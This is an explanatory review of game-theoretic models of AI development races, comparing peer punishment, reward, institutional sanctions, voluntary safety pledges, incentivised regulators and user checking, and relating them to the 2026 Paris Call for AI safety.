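When PS and RS players are both present, PS outcompetes RS, just as AS does. PS players are safe, so RS players speed them up but get no reward in return. The amount of unsafe behaviour is about the same as with punishment alone. Han and colleagues infer that developers left to themselves are more likely to punish than to reward each other.

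### Over-regulation

At a risk of 0.1, developers earn more if all are unsafe than if all are safe. But the sanction in the table that slows the punisher only a little makes them safe 96% of the time, because a PS player who can outrun her rival wins at any level of risk. Average earnings fall from 69 a round to about 52. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, although here competitors impose the sanctions. It happens only when the sanction leaves the punisher faster than the unsafe developer. The equal slowdown of 1.125 has no effect at this risk.

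Reward avoids the problem because of free-riding. Even if RS players displace AU players for a time, AS players soon replace the RS players, and at low risk AU players soon replace the AS players.

That counts as a success only if unsafe development is the best the developers can do at low risk, which is no longer true once strong rewards exist. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, a population of RS players would earn 126 a round, while a population of AU players would earn at most 77, even if disasters never happened. Han and colleagues take the boundary of the innovation region from the model without rewards and keep using it after adding rewards.

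*AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, the researchers' popular account in The Conversation, associates over-regulation with long races, or "AI marathons", and says that short races need regulation most urgently. The 2021 analysis covers only short races, and over-regulation arises there when the risk is low and sanctions place little burden on the developer imposing them. By the model's own standard, then, sanctions can fail to help even in a short race.

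### Reward when the risk is unknown?

Han and colleagues advise punishing unsafe developers when a technology is known early to be high-risk, as with aircraft, medical products and biotechnology. When nobody knows how risky a technology is, they advise rewarding safe developers instead. They treat AI as one of these uncertain technologies, because people often learn what a new technology does only after it is in wide use. Rewards seem safer under such uncertainty because they cannot hold back fast development where it is beneficial.

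But a policy for unknown risk also has to account for the case where the risk is high. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, and incentives take little from the developers who use them (s_α = 0.1 and s_β = 0.75). Under reward, developers are unsafe either way. They earn 69 a round if the risk is low and 31 if it is high, or 50 on average. Under punishment, they are nearly always safe and earn about 51 in both cases. Reward is therefore slightly worse even by the developers' own earnings, and they earn more under it only if the low risk is somewhat more likely than the high one.

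This comparison still assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer. Han and colleagues defend the assumption by contrasting AI with climate change, where everyone bears the damage. They describe AI risk as falling more on individual developers or users, though the model gives users no payoff. In the example, the average disaster risk is 35% under reward and almost zero under punishment, so any harm to outsiders strengthens the case for punishment. If that harm is large enough, curbing unsafe development is not over-regulation, even at a risk of 0.1. The case for rewards under uncertainty therefore holds mainly for technologies whose failures ruin the company that made them but harm no one else.

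In this version of the model, only a developer that wins or ties the race can have a disaster, so a sanction that makes an unsafe developer lose removes its risk entirely. The model therefore overstates the benefit of punishment if a losing developer's unsafe products can still do damage.

Han and colleagues address their advice to policy makers. Unlike a PS or RS player, a regulator isn't in the race, loses no speed when it imposes a sanction and has no AS players to undercut it. The results on drift and free-riding therefore don't apply to it directly, and the thresholds would have to be recalculated with a regulator in the model. Over-regulation remained a concern in their later work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) explores tying sanctions to a pledge as a way to avoid it.

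## Institutional punishment in AI race models, 2021 to 2026

Peer punishment in the race model is prone to free-riding and can lead to over-regulation when risk is low. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han and colleagues let an institution outside the race punish developers, and they add a pledge so that only developers who promised to be safe can face a sanction.

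### How the pledge works

Before a race, each of the two developers can pledge to be safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. If a developer breaks it, either the rival or an institution slows that developer down. The paper's examples of institutions are the European Union and the United Nations. As in the earlier model, a rival that punishes also slows itself. Developers that decline the pledge can be unsafe without sanction.

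There are five strategies:

- PS players pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a rival who breaks it;
- AS-in players pledge and keep the pledge but never punish, which makes them second-order free-riders;
- AU-in players pledge and are unsafe anyway;
- AU-out players decline and are unsafe;
- AS-out players decline and are safe.

PS and AS-in players act safely if their rival has also pledged and unsafely otherwise. Institutional punishment makes the PS strategy unnecessary, which leaves four strategies.

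### Results with and without pledges

Without pledges, the institution slows every unsafe developer. If unsafe work proceeds at speed 1.5 and the sanction reduces that by 1, an unsafe developer moves at 0.5 and loses to any safe rival, however low the risk of disaster. Developers therefore end up choosing safe development even when the risk is only 0.1, which is over-regulation by the model's standard. A weaker sanction causes less over-regulation but is also less effective at preventing unsafe development in the dilemma region.

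Pledges change the outcome in much the same way whether the punishment comes from rivals or an institution. The table shows Han and colleagues' results for peer punishment.

| Region | Punishment without pledges | Punishment with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation (low risk) | Mostly safe if punishing is cheap and effective | Unsafe, mostly AU-out |
| Dilemma | Often unsafe if punishing is costly | Mostly safe: PS at lower risks, AS-out at higher ones |
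| Compliance (high risk) | Safe | Safe, mostly AS-out |

The payoffs show why AU-out players prevent over-regulation. If either developer declines, both are unsafe and each earns 77(1 − p_r) a round. If both pledge and keep their word, each earns 51, minus whatever the pledge costs them. With a free pledge, pledging therefore pays if

$$51>77(1-p_r),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_r>0.34$$

This is almost exactly the lower boundary of the dilemma region. The pledge turns a developer's private choice into a choice between all-safe and all-unsafe, so developers who copy higher earners end up with whichever has the higher payoff. At a risk of 0.1, AU-out players earn 69 and spread. At 0.6, they earn 31, while pledgers earn 51 when they meet each other.

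This depends on pledgers being willing to drop safety. If they stayed safe against an AU-out player, that player would win the whole prize, as AU players do against AS players in the original race. In an appendix, Han and colleagues test a version in which AS-in players are safe against everyone. They find similar levels of safety, but PS players in that version still turn unsafe when a rival declines to pledge.

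The sanction is needed against AU-in players, who pledge falsely. They persist when punishing a rival also slows the punisher a lot. Suppose punishment slows both players by 1. A PS player who meets a false pledger then stops completely, and the false pledger reaches the prize at a speed of 0.5. At a risk of 0.6, the false pledger earns only about 22 a round, less than the 51 that PS players earn from each other, so false pledgers can't easily invade a population of PS players. But AS-in players can replace PS players by drift, as AS players do in the race without pledges. False pledgers then earn 61 against AS-in players, who don't punish them.

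If punishing slows the punisher by only 0.3, she moves at a speed of 0.7 and beats the false pledger. Institutional punishment works better because it doesn't slow the honest developer at all and AS-in players can't undermine it. False pledging can then be advantageous only if the sanctioned offender is still at least as fast as a safe developer.

Han and colleagues present the pledge as a way to regulate without knowing how risky a technology is. The developers in their model don't need to know either, because they copy whoever earns more. But these earnings are averages that include the losses from disasters. Real developers would have to learn about a rare disaster from experience, and until one happened, the unsafe developers would look more successful.

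### Declining a pledge and opting out

Declining the pledge plays a similar role to opting out in the 2010 model. A lone pledger among AU-out players, like a lone contributor among non-participants, finds no partner and earns the same as the others. In the dilemma region, two pledgers who meet earn more. Cooperation can start with a few players in both models because the others cannot exploit them.

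But a non-participant in the 2010 model leaves the joint effort and earns a safe income. The race model has no strategy for leaving the race, so a developer who declines the pledge keeps racing and can still win. At a risk of 0.6, her refusal cuts her rival's earnings from 51 to 31 if the rival would have kept a pledge.

In the 2010 model, the safe income is also always lower than what a group of contributors earns, so contributors eventually replace non-participants. A developer's earnings from declining to pledge depend on the risk, and when the risk is below 0.34 they exceed what pledgers earn, so pledgers cannot re-establish themselves. Han and colleagues count this outcome as a success because they measure welfare by the developers' earnings.

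### An institution that nobody pays for

Like a pool punisher's fund, the institution in this model is in place before anyone offends, but the developers don't pay for it. They may give up other options when they make a pledge, but that loss doesn't fund the sanctions. Han and colleagues leave the institution's own costs to future work.

An institution of this kind always acts, and players can't abandon it for a better strategy, as Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues point out in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026). It is also more reliable than detection in the 2020 race model, where unsafe developers were detected only with some probability.

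| | Who pays | When | Can players free-ride on enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | The punisher, in money (2010) or speed (2021) | After an offence | Yes |
| Pool punishment (2010) | Every pool punisher | Before the game, even if nobody then offends | Yes, unless the fund fines those who don't pay |
| Institutional punishment (2021) | No player | Never | No, since there is nothing to pay |

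No players pay into a sanctioning fund in the race models that Han and colleagues published in 2020 and 2021, or in the 2026 race experiments by Fernández Domingos and Han, and by Pham and colleagues. Other race models may include such players. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the joint evolution of AI development and regulation as a direction for future research.

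A simple example, not taken from these papers, suggests what a fund could change. Among safe developers who earn 51 a round, a pool punisher who pays a fee G in money earns 51 − G, or 50.5 if the fee is 0.5. Developers who don't pay still earn 51, so they do slightly better, as in the 2010 model. Fining them somewhat more than 0.5 would remove that advantage.

Now suppose that contributing slows a developer by 1%, for example because she lends staff to a joint inspection body. Two developers who contribute still earn about 50.5 each. But if only one contributes, the other is slightly faster, wins the whole prize and earns about 101, while the contributor earns 1. A fine would have to exceed 50 a round to remove the temptation not to contribute. Slowing the non-contributor by a little over 1% from the start would work just as well. Sanctions on non-contributors therefore matter more here than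 in the 2010 game, at least in a short race with a single large prize.

### Regulators who need incentives

Real regulators may not always do their job. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a race in which enforcement depends on what regulators earn. Their model has 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators, and the government requires every company to work with a regulator. A good regulator spends 1 on better tests and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a bad one spends nothing and catches nobody. A company that gets caught has to slow down, to half the speed of a safe company in the main example.

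Companies see how good their regulator is before they choose a strategy. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a good regulator. The government pays the regulators. Bova and colleagues compare two ways of doing so, each with a payment of 1.2 per company.

A bounty pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. This fails because companies behave safely under a good regulator, so she catches nobody and earns −1, while a bad regulator earns 0. The bounty of 1.2 is also too small. Even if every company were unsafe, a good regulator would collect only 0.72 on average and lose 0.28 overall. A bounty above 1.67 would cover her costs in that case, but only until companies began to behave safely.

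The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays every regulator but takes the money back from one who misses an unsafe company. If companies are safe only under good regulators, a good regulator now earns 0.2 and a bad one earns 0. In simulations with a disaster risk of 0.6, many regulators become good and companies are safe much more often.

Enforcement still lapses occasionally. If companies drift to being safe whether the regulator is good or bad, a bad regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Regulators then stop investing in tests, and unsafe companies return. Good regulators decline faster than peer punishers do through drift in the 2010 model, because good regulation costs money even when every company is safe.

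Bova and colleagues also model a government that regulates companies directly, with the same detection rate of 0.6. This government makes all companies in the dilemma region safe, but it also over-regulates by slowing unsafe companies at low risk, where their speed is a benefit in the model. Private regulators mostly stop testing at low risk, since testing isn't worthwhile if companies stay unsafe anyway, and Bova and colleagues see this as an advantage. When they add harm to people outside the race, however, over-regulation matters less, and with enough harm it is no longer an important concern. They suggest combining private regulators with voluntary pledges, but note that pledges don't account for harm to outsiders.

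The vigilant incentive works only if the government eventually finds out which companies were unsafe. The model therefore still relies on an institution that never fails, though that institution now checks the regulators. Bova and colleagues leave open whether taxpayers, AI companies or users would pay for the incentives. If companies had to pay voluntarily, they could again leave the cost to others.

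### Users who check, and peers who punish

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds users who can check whether a product is safe. The model is a repeated game between a user and a developer, with no race. The developer earns 4 each round the user adopts its product, and safety reduces its payoff by 0.5. An institution imposes a fixed penalty v on an unsafe developer whose product is in use.

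If users never check, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round and an unsafe one earns 4 minus the penalty v, so v has to exceed 0.5 for safe development to earn more. A user who checks can leave after one unsafe round. In a ten-round game with a penalty of only 0.1, an unsafe developer who meets such a user averages 0.39 a round, against 3.5 for a safe one, so losing the user is a much bigger deterrent than the penalty.

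But checking also lowers users' payoffs. Once developers are safe, users who adopt without checking avoid that loss and free-ride on enforcement by other users, whose checks keep developers honest. In Bashir and colleagues' simulations with a penalty of 0.1, all developers become safe if checking lowers a user's payoff only slightly. If each check lowers it by 0.5, developers alternate between mostly safe and mostly unsafe. If each check lowers it by 1, users end up rejecting the product and developers end up unsafe.

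Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires both a penalty larger than the cost of safety and affordable checking, but in their results one is sometimes enough without the other. Cheap checking works in the simulation with a penalty of 0.1, and a penalty above 0.5 keeps developers acting safely once everyone uses the product, even if nobody checks. But such a penalty can't make developers act safely when nobody uses the product, because they then have no sales to lose and save money by skipping safety.

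Nguyen and colleagues combine an institution with peer punishment and peer reward. They use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Their simulations place 10,000 players on a grid, where each plays against four neighbours. Players can defect, only cooperate, cooperate while punishing defectors, or cooperate while rewarding cooperators. The institution can take 1 per interaction from any type of player, including punishers. Nguyen and colleagues let it penalise punishers because authorities may regard private punishment as vigilantism.

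Fining defectors gives the most cooperation. At every cost and strength of peer sanctions that Nguyen and colleagues tried, fining peer punishers brings cooperation close to zero, below its level without an institution. The fine falls on players who cooperate and also restrain defectors. The institution can't easily restrain defectors in their place, because a defector fined 1 still earns 4 against a cooperator, more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

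In many of these settings, however, there was little cooperation to destroy. When a peer sanction takes 0.6 from the punisher and 0.4 or 1 from the target, cooperation disappears whatever the institution does. The institution's choice of whom to fine matters when the target loses 3, but even the best policy then preserves less than a third of the initial cooperation, leaving fewer than a quarter of the players cooperating at the end. The result gives regulators reason to be careful about penalising developers who report or refuse to work with unsafe rivals, although the model does not include a race for a prize.

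### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, differs greatly from the pledge in the 2021 model. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing the known risks of their models, supporting independent evaluation where appropriate, and building in ways to shut models down. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

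The declaration includes no sanction for a company that breaks its word. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that it also sets no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks effective enforcement. In the 2021 model, honest developers have no defence against those who pledge falsely if pledges carry no sanction. National law could supply sanctions, and the declaration calls for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage. Its provisions on independent evaluation and whistleblowers could help expose broken promises, which are always detected in the model.

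The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, and said that others could still join. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine governments, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. In the model, pledgers drop safety when they race against a developer who has declined to pledge. The Paris Call has no such exception, so its signatories have promised to be safe even when racing against developers who have not signed.
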